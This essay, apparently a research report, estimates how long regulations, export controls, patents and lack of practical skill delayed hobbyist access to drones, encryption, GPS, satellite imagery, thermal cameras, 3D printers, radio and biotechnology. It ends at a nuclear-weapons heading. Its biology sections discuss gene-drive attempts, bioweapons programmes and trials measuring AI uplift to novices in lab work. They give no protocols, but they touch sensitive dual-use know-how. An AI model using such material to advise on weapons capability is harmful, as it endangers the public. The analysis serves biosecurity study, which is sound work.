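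In October 2024 US customs began holding DJI shipments under a law against forced labour, and parts have been hard to find since, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. DroneXL (2025) reported that by June 2025 DJI's American stock was almost gone, from its cheapest model to its professional ones. Tariffs also raised costs. Pyrodrone, a hobby parts shop, told customers that most of its Chinese parts carried a 125% tariff, the rate the US set in April 2025 and cut the following month. Another shop, GetFPV, said each import cost it more than twice as much as before. Both had absorbed much of the extra cost but warned that some prices would rise.

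Almost every drone contains radio equipment, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve before it goes on sale in the US. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New foreign models cannot go on sale, but shops can still sell models approved earlier and owners can keep flying theirs (Scientific American, *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Drones, Citing National Security Risks*). DJI alone had 70 to 90% of the American market. The rule also keeps out the Potensic Atom 3, a camera drone that competes with DJI's (Mhatre, 2026, *Americans Are Missing Out On Yet Another Great Budget-Friendly Drone*).

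Until January 2028, the FCC exempts drones with at least 65% American components by value and drones on the military's approved list, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. An FCC notice also exempts toys, but only if they fly for ten minutes or less and have no brushless motors, which nearly all serious hobby drones use.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed going further and banning imports and sales of foreign drones it had already approved if they have features it calls "military-grade". The seven categories include thermal cameras, aircraft of 55 pounds or more, and LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. DroneXL points out that the LiDAR category would cover the DJI Neo 2, a 151-gram drone that uses a laser with an eight-metre range to avoid obstacles. Under the proposal, owners could keep flying drones they had already bought. *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described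 the ban as a proposal on 1 December.

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) set new tariffs from 3 September 2026. The rate is 25% for drones of up to 25 kilograms and 100% for heavier ones or any with thermal imaging, with lower rates for some allies. A 25% tariff on certain parts follows on 9 February 2027, but hobbyists disagree about which parts it covers. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Expansion of Tariffs on UAS* (2026) lists motors, flight controllers, batteries and radio links among them, which would cover most of what a home builder buys. DroneXL reads the tariff as much narrower, covering items such as propellers and undercarriages.

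None of this has put drones above the hobbyist price. A 25% tariff on a $700 drone adds at most $175, and even at double the price most camera drones would cost far less than $5,000. The greater problem is finding a drone, or a spare part after a crash. American manufacturers can't easily fill the gap because, as the White House acknowledges, many of them depend on foreign motors, speed controllers and batteries. NBC News interviewed twelve manufacturers, investors and other experts who, according to DroneXL (2026), agreed that the US could not replace Chinese drones at competitive prices for years. The FCC argues that the rules are building a domestic industry, and counts more than $4 billion of investment in American drone companies and related manufacturers since December 2025.

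The number of drones in recreational use was already falling before the FCC's rule. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimates that it dropped by 11% in 2025, to about 1.6 million, and suggests that people who took up drones during the pandemic may be giving them up. Monthly registrations of new owners had been falling since at least 2023. The FAA expects the fleet to shrink until 2027 and then recover, but its forecast excludes proposed rules, including the "military-grade" ban.

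## How long did laws, export controls and patents hold hobbyists back?

The American restrictions on foreign drones are too recent to show how long they will delay hobbyists, but the delays from older rules can be estimated. A rule's delay is the time between when hobbyists would have gained a capability without it and when they actually did. The first date is always a guess, but it is a better guess when affordable equipment was already on sale or when another country had no such rule.

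### Encryption software

Public-key encryption lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the idea first. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* dates Ellis's proposal to 1970, and Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997. The secrecy delayed the public by only about three years, because Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in 1976 and the inventors of RSA published a practical version in 1977. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ was reportedly reluctant to use its discovery because it was unsure the method was safe.

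American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it without a licence was a crime, though Americans could use what they liked at home. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email on an ordinary PC. He hurried it out because of a Senate bill that would have pressed makers of communications equipment to give the government access to messages, so the threat of a rule probably shortened the lag. Zimmermann (2021) recalls giving the program to a couple of friends, who distributed it, and it soon spread abroad. Its first cipher was weak, but volunteers helped produce a much stronger version, PGP 2.0, in September 1992.

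Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, and a grand jury in San Jose began hearing evidence, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. The investigation lasted three years and made PGP more popular. In 1995 Zimmermann had MIT Press print the program's source code as a book and applied for a licence to export it. BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains that if officials allowed the book's export, they could hardly prosecute someone for sending the same text electronically, and if they refused, they would probably lose in court on free-speech grounds. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. That June, *Zimmermann’s Senate testimony* (1996) described PGP as the worldwide standard for encrypting email.

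The government then loosened the rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the ordinary export controls, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and programmers could post free source code after notifying the government.

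The export rules added almost nothing to the delay for people willing to find and install PGP, but they delayed strong encryption by about five years for people abroad who used whatever their software came with. In the mid-1990s Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which have 65,536 times fewer possibilities than the 56-bit keys of DES. A French researcher broke one in eight days in 1995. From 1997 a free Australian program, Fortify, restored full strength to exported copies of Netscape, but most users abroad had probably never heard of it.

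MIT's patent on RSA was also an obstacle in the US. American users of PGP were on doubtful legal ground until 1994, when MIT began distributing a version with licensed code for non-commercial use. Public-key encryption took 19 years to get from institutions (1973) to hobbyists (1992), though anyone could read how it worked after the first three years. Most of the wait was probably for home computers fast enough to do the arithmetic, for email, and for somebody to write a usable program.

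### The blurred GPS signal

From March 1990, the US military deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal under a policy called Selective Availability. GPS satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver calculates its distance from each one by how long the signal took to arrive. The military made the satellites' clocks wander by small amounts that only military receivers could correct. The signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by 300 billionths of a second produces a distance error of about 90 metres.

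The US military degraded the civilian GPS signal to restore an advantage it had expected to have. GPS's designers anticipated accuracy of 10 metres from the military signal and 100 metres from the civilian one, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In tests, the civilian signal was several times more accurate than that.

Receivers were getting cheaper at the same time. According to GPS World, the Californian company Trimble sold its first receiver for $100,000 in October 1984. Magellan's first handheld model cost $3,000 in 1989, or about $8,000 in 2026 dollars. Its 1990 successor cost $1,990, almost exactly the hobbyist price, according to Westport Tech Museum's *Magellan NAV 1000 Pro GPS System*. Allowing for inflation, receiver prices had halved about once a year since 1984. By the late 1990s, basic handheld models cost between $100 and $200.

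The policy caused problems for the armed forces within a year. They did not have enough military receivers for the 1991 Gulf War and had to use civilian ones, so the government temporarily switched the blurring off, according to the Science Museum Group's *Magellan 1000M GPS receiver, 1990*.

President Clinton ended the blurring of civilian GPS signals just after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Receivers everywhere became more accurate within a minute or two, without modification. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a US government page, predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports a proportionally larger improvement at a station in Kentucky, where 95% of readings fell within 45.0 metres of the centre on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. That station's professional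 receiver used two frequencies to correct for the upper atmosphere. An ordinary handheld user could expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). On 3 May an American hobbyist started the pastime of geocaching by hiding a bucket of trinkets in an Oregon wood and posting the coordinates online.

A person could therefore buy a suitable receiver for the hobbyist price in 1990 but could not get 20-metre accuracy from it alone until 2000. The rule probably caused less than ten years of delay, with seven as the low estimate, because the satellite network did not give continuous worldwide coverage until the end of 1993. People could also get around the rule with extra equipment if they were near a fixed station that broadcast corrections. From the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard ran such stations for ships. Each station used its known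 position to measure the error in the signal, and its corrections gave accuracy of one to three metres.

The military replaced the blurring with ways to deny GPS in a particular region. In September 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites without the blurring feature, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to *Selective Availability*.

### Pictures from orbit

American spy satellites could photograph objects about a metre across by the mid-1960s. The public could not buy pictures that sharp until about 35 years later, after Space Imaging's IKONOS satellite reached orbit in September 1999. This lag applies only to using the technology, since no household has built a satellite that can take such pictures.

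For much of that time American policy limited civilian satellites to detail no finer than about ten metres. The US dropped the limit in 1988, after ten-metre pictures from a French satellite had gone on sale and the Soviet Union had begun selling sharper ones. Since a 1992 act, every American operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In March 1994 a presidential policy made clear that companies could sell pictures with one-metre detail, and Space Imaging got its licence within weeks. The company took another five years to put a satellite into orbit, losing its first in a failed launch.

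If the US had issued such licences in 1986, when the French satellite proved there was a market, a similar company might have flown a satellite in the early 1990s. The rules therefore added perhaps eight years at most. The rest of the 35 years reflects the cost of a satellite, which was hundreds of millions of dollars and took many paying customers to cover.

The licences also let the government order a company to withhold pictures for national security, a power known as shutter control. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

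Later rules depended increasingly on what foreigners were selling. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those available elsewhere. Officials set the limit at two metres and did not lower it to 40 centimetres until 2020. That year NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) sorted satellites into three tiers. According to The Space Review, satellites whose images are much the same as those from foreign systems face few limits, because restricting them would achieve little. In July 2023 NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions on the most advanced American satellites. Restrictions on some types of imaging then covered less than 1% of the Earth's surface, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

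Access tightened again soon afterwards. In 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified satellite pictures it had bought. After the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet Labs, a Californian company that photographs most of the world's land every day, delayed its pictures of the region by four days and then by fourteen. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Its competitor Vantor also restricted access, but said this was its own policy.

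SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East pictures. Later that month the European Union agreed to delay its free Copernicus satellite pictures of the Gulf by 24 hours, again after an American request (Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026)). By November the American companies' limits covered much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which summarises *New York Times* reporting. The limits were still in place on 2 December, when NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

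The limits made satellite pictures slower and harder to get, though CJR's account suggests that determined people could often find substitutes. Journalists bought high-resolution pictures from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. The *Washington Post* checked pictures released by Iran against older ones from Planet and new ones from Copernicus, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites. No evidence has emerged that Iran used pictures from American companies. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would be enough to stop enemies from using the pictures to choose targets, and that an indefinite delay was harder to justify.

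### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera forms a picture from the heat objects give off. Early military models needed bulky cooling systems. In the 1980s, American companies under secret military contracts developed sensors that work at room temperature, which made small, cheap cameras possible.

US export rules classify thermal cameras partly by how many pictures they take per second. Those that take nine or fewer fall into a less restricted category and can be shipped to most countries without a licence. Nine pictures a second is enough to find a draught or an overheating fuse, but too slow to follow something moving quickly. Manufacturers responded by selling slow versions. OEM Cameras' *Export Conditions*, for instance, lists cameras that take 7.5 pictures a second under the less restricted category. The FLIR One and the Seek Thermal, phone cameras released in 2014 at about $350 and $200,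 both took fewer than nine. The rule did not cover sales inside the US, but making one slow model for every country was simpler.

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs these controls, stopped requiring licences to export certain faster cameras to 36 destinations because similar cameras were becoming available worldwide. It also began requiring a licence to export software that increases a camera's frame rate. In 2013 hobbyists changed the software on a FLIR camera costing about $1,000 to unlock the resolution of a model costing several times as much, after finding that both contained the same sensor.

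The rules probably did not delay cheap thermal cameras, since the main obstacle was the price of the sensor. But they may have kept fast ones out of the cheapest price range for about six years. By the early 2020s, Chinese companies were selling phone cameras that took 25 pictures a second for about what the slow American ones had cost. When BIS loosened its rules again in 2024, this time for military buyers in mostly allied countries, it acknowledged that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, now make and sell such cameras widely (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Cameras Revised*). It kept the licence requirement for bare sensors, which are harder to make than the cameras built around them.

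### The 3D-printing patent

In the late 1980s Scott Crump, an American engineer, developed a way to build objects layer by layer from thin lines of melted plastic. He co-founded Stratasys, which began selling printers in the early 1990s and held a broad patent on the method until October 2009.

In March 2009 Stratasys's cheapest 3D printer still cost $14,900, or about $23,000 in 2026 dollars, according to CAD News' *Greater affordability makes 3D printing available to more designers and engineers* (2009). Futurism's *A Host of Soon-to-be-Expired Patents are Set to Revolutionize 3D Printing* credits the patent's expiry with a fall in printer prices from over $10,000 to under $1,000. The law firm Finnegan (2013) also describes a boom after the expiry, when printers that had cost thousands of dollars sold for hundreds within a few years.

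The dates do not quite fit this explanation. RepRap, a project to design a printer that could make many of its own parts, began at the University of Bath in 2004, and its first design, Darwin, was copying its own parts by May 2008. British patent law helped, because it exempts private, non-commercial use. MakerBot, a New York start-up, began selling a kit for $750 in spring 2009, about six months before the patent expired. Hobbyists knew about the patent. In an online discussion reproduced by 3D Printing Industry, one called it "the Big One" and said there was no real way around it, while another wondered whether a British company selling Darwin kits was breaking the law.

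The patent therefore did little to stop people from building their own printers, but it probably discouraged companies from selling them. Without it, a company might have sold a cheap printer a few years earlier, but the motors and control chips also had to become cheap and easy to use, and nobody had a good open design before RepRap. The patent may have delayed cheap printers by up to about five years, or not at all.

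Other patents remained after 2009. In November 2013 Stratasys sued the company behind the Afinia, a well-reviewed desktop printer (Make's *Stratasys Sues Afinia* (2013)). Stratasys's patent on a heated chamber, which keeps the plastic from warping as it cools, lasted until February 2021. Its expiry changed little, according to 3D Printing Journal's *the last Stratasys patent on the heated build chamber*, although many people had expected a wave of cheaper industrial printers. The 2009 expiry had more effect, perhaps because a community of hobbyists already had a working design and was waiting to sell it.

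### Amateur radio

Hobbyists had radio before there were rules on it. Guglielmo Marconi demonstrated wireless telegraphy to the British Post Office in 1896, and by 1905, about nine years later, Americans could buy a simple transmitter and receiver by mail for less than $10, or roughly $300 in 2026 dollars. *United States Early Radio History* (2007) notes that, until late 1912, amateurs were free to set up stations wherever they wished.

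Amateur radio operators often interfered with naval and commercial messages. *An Act to regulate radio communication*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1912, required a licence for every transmitter whose signals crossed state lines, and limited most amateurs to one kilowatt of power and wavelengths of 200 metres or less. Professionals thought such short waves were nearly useless over long distances.

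Amateurs adapted by passing messages from station to station, and in 1914 they founded the American Radio Relay League to organise this. In April 1917, when the US entered the First World War, the government closed every amateur station, and amateurs could not transmit again until autumn 1919. That two-and-a-half-year shutdown is the clearest delay any of these rules caused. The wavelength limit unintentionally led amateurs to keep experimenting with short waves, and in November 1923 American and French amateurs held a two-way conversation across the Atlantic on about 100 metres. Governments and companies then wanted those wavelengths too, and international agreements soon confined amateurs to a few narrow bands.

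### Which rules held

| Rule | In force | What hobbyists lacked | Years it plausibly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption export rules | loosened 1996 to 2000 | strong encryption in browsers sold abroad | 0 for PGP users, about 5 for others |
| GPS blurring | 1990 to 2000 | accuracy of about 20 metres | 7 to 10 |
| US limits on satellite pictures | loosened 1988 to 1994 | one-metre detail | up to 8 |
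| Thermal camera export rules | loosened from 2009 | cheap cameras with fast frame rates | up to about 6 |
| Stratasys patent | until 2009 | cheap printers from companies | 0 to 5 |
| US radio rules | from 1912 | long wavelengths, and all transmitting in 1917 to 1919 | 2.5 for the shutdown |

A common idea is that rules work better on physical goods with few makers than on software, and the two extremes in the table support it. Only the US government operated GPS satellites, so its blurring of the signal reached every civilian receiver in the world. PGP was a file that anyone could copy, so the export rules could not contain it after the first copy left the country.

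Amateur radio is a counterexample. Thousands of people could build a transmitter from simple parts, yet the government restricted them and then shut them down. This worked largely because transmitting is hard to hide. Anyone nearby with a receiver could hear an illegal station, and inspectors could track it down. The authorities had no similar way to detect someone using PGP at home.

In browsers, though, the export rules did weaken the encryption that most foreigners used, because a few American companies made the popular browsers and had to follow American law. The effects outlasted the rules. In 2015, many websites still accepted the weak 512-bit "export" keys, which anyone could by then break cheaply on rented computers.

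The printer patent failed in a different way. Stratasys had a legal monopoly on a physical machine, but hobbyists could buy the parts, which were ordinary motors, heaters and chips sold for other purposes. A rule on a finished product is weak if people can assemble the product from parts the rule does not cover.

Whether the rule-maker can reach every possible supplier is a better predictor of whether a restriction will hold than whether the technology is physical. The US could reach every supplier of GPS, of satellite pictures until France and the Soviet Union began selling their own, and of thermal cameras until Chinese factories caught up. Proposed limits on AI chips rely on the same reach, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. That reach can disappear gradually. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply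 pictures of the areas that American companies were withholding in 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported.

Foreign competition also gives governments a reason to abandon a rule, because the rule then costs their own companies sales without stopping anyone. BIS gave that reason for loosening its thermal camera rules in 2009 and 2024, and NOAA's 2020 tiers take foreign availability into account. This may be why none of the delays in the table is much longer than ten years. But the table includes only technologies that eventually reached individuals, so it leaves out the rules that worked best, such as the controls on nuclear material.

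## When was practical skill the obstacle?

People who buy a GPS receiver or a camera drone can usually use it within an hour. But in laboratory work, someone can own all the right equipment, follow published instructions and still fail at an experiment for months. Biology is the clearest case, because its tools became cheap faster than people learned to use them.

### How cheap the tools became

In 1973 the American biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues reported joining pieces of DNA from different sources and putting the result into living cells, which copied it. This technique, recombinant DNA, is the foundation of genetic engineering. By the 1990s, about twenty years later, companies were selling schools kits for about $100 that let a class do one part of this, putting a ready-made gene into harmless microbes.

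Amateurs waited longer to do their own projects. DIYbio, a network of amateur biologists, began in Boston in 2008, and Genspace, one of the first community laboratories, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Members paid around $100 a month to share its equipment. Some hobbyists had already equipped home laboratories with second-hand machines for a few thousand dollars, so cheap equipment was probably not the only attraction. Members of a community laboratory could also learn from experienced people.

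The cost of reading DNA fell much faster than the cost of computing. The Human Genome Project, an international public programme, finished the first human genome in 2003. It cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or more than $6 billion today, though that covered much besides reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading another genome would have cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 by 2022. The cost halved roughly every fourteen months over that period. It fell about a thousandfold between late 2007 and late 2011, as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

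From 2016, customers could mail a saliva sample to a company and have their whole genome sequenced for $999. People who wanted to sequence DNA themselves could buy the MinION, a stapler-sized sequencer that plugs into a laptop, which the British company Oxford Nanopore was selling for $1,000 in 2015. It uses disposable cartridges that cost up to $900 each. One is enough for a microbe, but a human genome needs several, which brings the total to about the hobbyist price.

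CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, reached hobbyists faster still. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the key paper in 2012, and other teams used the tool to edit living cells early in 2013. In late 2015 Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher, raised money online for hobby CRISPR kits. In 2016 Zayner's company, The ODIN, was selling them by mail for about $150.

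| What the person does | First done | Affordable to one person | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a ready-made gene into microbes with a kit | 1973 | 1990s | about 20 years |
| Reads a microbe's whole genome at home | 1995 | 2015 | 20 years |
| Pays a company to read a human genome | 2003 | 2016 | 13 years |
| Makes one preset CRISPR edit with a kit | 2013 | 2016 | 3 years |

CRISPR kits reached individuals quickly, but they provide only a very small capability. The company chooses the edit, prepares the materials and writes the instructions, so the buyer counts as a user of gene editing, not a maker. In 2017 Zayner tried something harder, injecting an arm with CRISPR material meant to make the muscle grow, but the injection had no visible effect.

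### What students copied within two years

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that biotechnology is spreading very quickly from leading scientists to students. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute about the book, Ord said that university students in science competitions had replicated both CRISPR and gene drives within two years. At that speed, a technique that only one person in the world can perform spreads to tens of thousands of people in a couple of years, and soon to millions. Ord worries that a group that large will eventually include someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

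The competition is iGEM, in which student teams spend several months on a genetic engineering project. The claim is broadly right for CRISPR, which several teams used in 2013, little more than a year after the 2012 paper. They worked in university laboratories under experienced supervisors. Scientists could also get much of the genetic material they needed from Addgene, a non-profit that stores and copies such samples and supplies them to institutions, not private individuals. It had sent out tens of thousands of CRISPR samples by 2016. Ord's estimate of how many people could soon use the technique is therefore plausible, but nearly all of them were trained scientists or their students.

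The claim is wrong for gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. In 2016 a University of Minnesota team tried to build one in a harmless laboratory microbe, along with a second drive to reverse the first. This was only 11 months after a key paper showed that the idea worked (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022, *iGEM and Gene Drives*). The team got some components working but never built a functioning gene drive.

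The students in *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive* (Swetlitz, 2016) downloaded a published genetic sequence and ordered the DNA from a company that supplied iGEM teams for free. They then spent months trying to assemble the pieces, delayed by contaminated equipment and a fridge that was not cold enough. By the deadline they had not assembled any of the gene drive, and the reversal drive still lacked one of its three pieces. An experienced technician would probably have noticed the fridge problem sooner.

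The episode still supports part of Ord's argument, because students attempted a new technique when iGEM's safety committee thought it had several years to write a policy. Kenneth Oye, who co-chaired the committee, told Swetlitz that a serious attempt by students was a warning: "If they can do stuff, you know it's coming soon." Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive expert at MIT, thought this project was not dangerous.

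iGEM published a policy in February 2017 that bans gene drives unless the committee grants an exception, and requires teams that want one to consult experts. Six teams reported gene drive projects over the next two years, but the committee found that none of them was really working on one. As of the 2022 paper, no team had done gene drive research in the competition since Minnesota. Community laboratories had their own limits. In 2016 one in Virginia did not allow gene drive work, and one in California required its safety committee to approve every project.

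### Why instructions are not enough

Scholars call the know-how that comes with practice tacit knowledge, or tacit skill. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. In the 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with someone who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success.

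Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, applied the idea to past biological weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with scientists from the Soviet and American programmes. She argues that money and materials mattered less than whether an organisation let its staff learn from each other. When the Soviet programme moved work to a new plant, it sent experienced people and full written instructions, but the plant still needed years to get the same results.

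Secrecy slowed learning. Managers who feared leaks split the work among groups that could not talk freely, so problems that one group had already solved came up again in another. Chip makers, who don't need to hide in this way, also send experienced engineers when they open a factory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same weakness in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that Ord gives as an example of a group with destructive aims. It had money, equipment and some trained scientists, but its leaders valued loyalty above competence and kept people apart. Its attempts to make biological weapons failed, though it killed 13 people with a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

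Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, reached a similar conclusion in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She interviewed the scientists behind some much-publicised laboratory experiments and found that the work had relied on years of practice in particular laboratories and included steps that other professionals had trouble repeating from the published description. Commentators had treated the experiments as proof that outsiders would soon be able to repeat them.

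This evidence has limits. Most of the programmes date from the twentieth century, and they were trying to produce weapons in quantity, which is much harder than doing an experiment once. Some were also badly run for reasons unrelated to skill. Companies now sell many steps that scientists used to do by hand. The Minnesota students, for example, could order their DNA instead of making it. Collins, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel show most convincingly that documents alone transfer skill poorly. An AI model can also answer questions and comment on photographs, so whether their finding applies to it needs a direct test.

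### Trials with novices

The largest such test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters off.

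Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that does not cause disease, and measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. No human could help them. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

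The main measure was the share of people who completed the three middle tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actually completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Actually completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people finished all three tasks, five of them without AI. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, but a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if AI made no difference. The gap was clearer among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average.

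Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times, where a figure below 1 would mean AI made success less likely. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

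So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants may also have used AI poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though neither uploading more images nor using AI more heavily predicted success at growing cells. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a novice could manage alone.

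The results only partly fit the usual account of tacit skill. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by working beside a mentor. More than half of the participants managed it without a mentor or AI. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it.

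In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published results from a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get microbes to make a human protein, some using only the internet and others also using ChatGPT o1. The AI group did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to show that AI was the reason.

AI has helped novices far more with work they can do entirely on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared people with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. AI models working alone often did better than novices with AI, so the novices were not using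 the models as effectively as possible.

### How much of the failure was bad advice?

In November 2026 researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a new analysis of the large trial, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrates on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the right pieces and a suitable way to join them. A person can work out both on a computer.

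Manual skill was a smaller obstacle in the AI group than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. Only 12 produced the correct result, so the success rate for the manual part appeared to be 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

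If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan were likely to be better at the rest of the work too, but correct advice would still have helped noticeably. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes the 2025 models made and handle badly written questions better, and the researchers expect future trials to find a larger benefit.

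But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so much of the difficulty was in the laboratory work itself.

### Is the obstacle wearing away?

There is good evidence that AI is reducing one part of the obstacle, which is knowing what to do. Models have improved several times since the trial, but they still have trouble with the judgement that experienced scientists use to plan their work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments up to a point where a laboratory had to choose its next step, then compared the agents' choices with the laboratory's own. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier results but seldom chose the right next experiment. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. That kind of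 weakness may not last long, and a benchmark of 20 tasks from one company gives only a rough measure of it.

Manual skill is changing more slowly, though the trial probably exaggerates how long a lack of it would delay a determined person. The trial's thirty-nine four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, so it measured how far beginners get in about four weeks of full-time work. Somebody who kept trying for a year, or got help at a community laboratory, would have a much better chance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's programmes show that even professionals can need years for harder work. Both findings are consistent with skill being a delay that varies with the difficulty of the task, from weeks for growing cells to many years for the most demanding projects.

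Robots could do much of the manual work. Companies such as Emerald Cloud Lab run laboratories where machines carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. But such laboratories are expensive, and their customers are mostly companies and universities. An individual would have to rent one, and the owner could check who they were and refuse the work. Unless the machines become cheap enough to own, individuals would need money and permission instead of skill.

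New trials with current models would settle more than further argument. One of the trial's senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running them about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, during which several new models came out. But it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The researcher suggests this baseline would make a future advantage from AI of, say, 15 percentage points easier to interpret.

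If AI keeps helping more with computer work than with manual work, the skill barrier should fall fastest in fields where people practice on a computer and mistakes show up quickly. Factoring large numbers was already such a case in 2026, and much of the engineering in training an AI model is similar.

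## What have individuals still not been able to make, and why?

No private person has made a nuclear weapon, a modern computer chip or a rocket that reached orbit. Governments first built a nuclear weapon in 1945 and reached orbit in 1957, and the basic science of all three technologies has been in textbooks for decades. Individuals have not caught up partly because they lack the practical skill, but also because each technology requires a material or a factory that they cannot get.

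### Nuclear weapons

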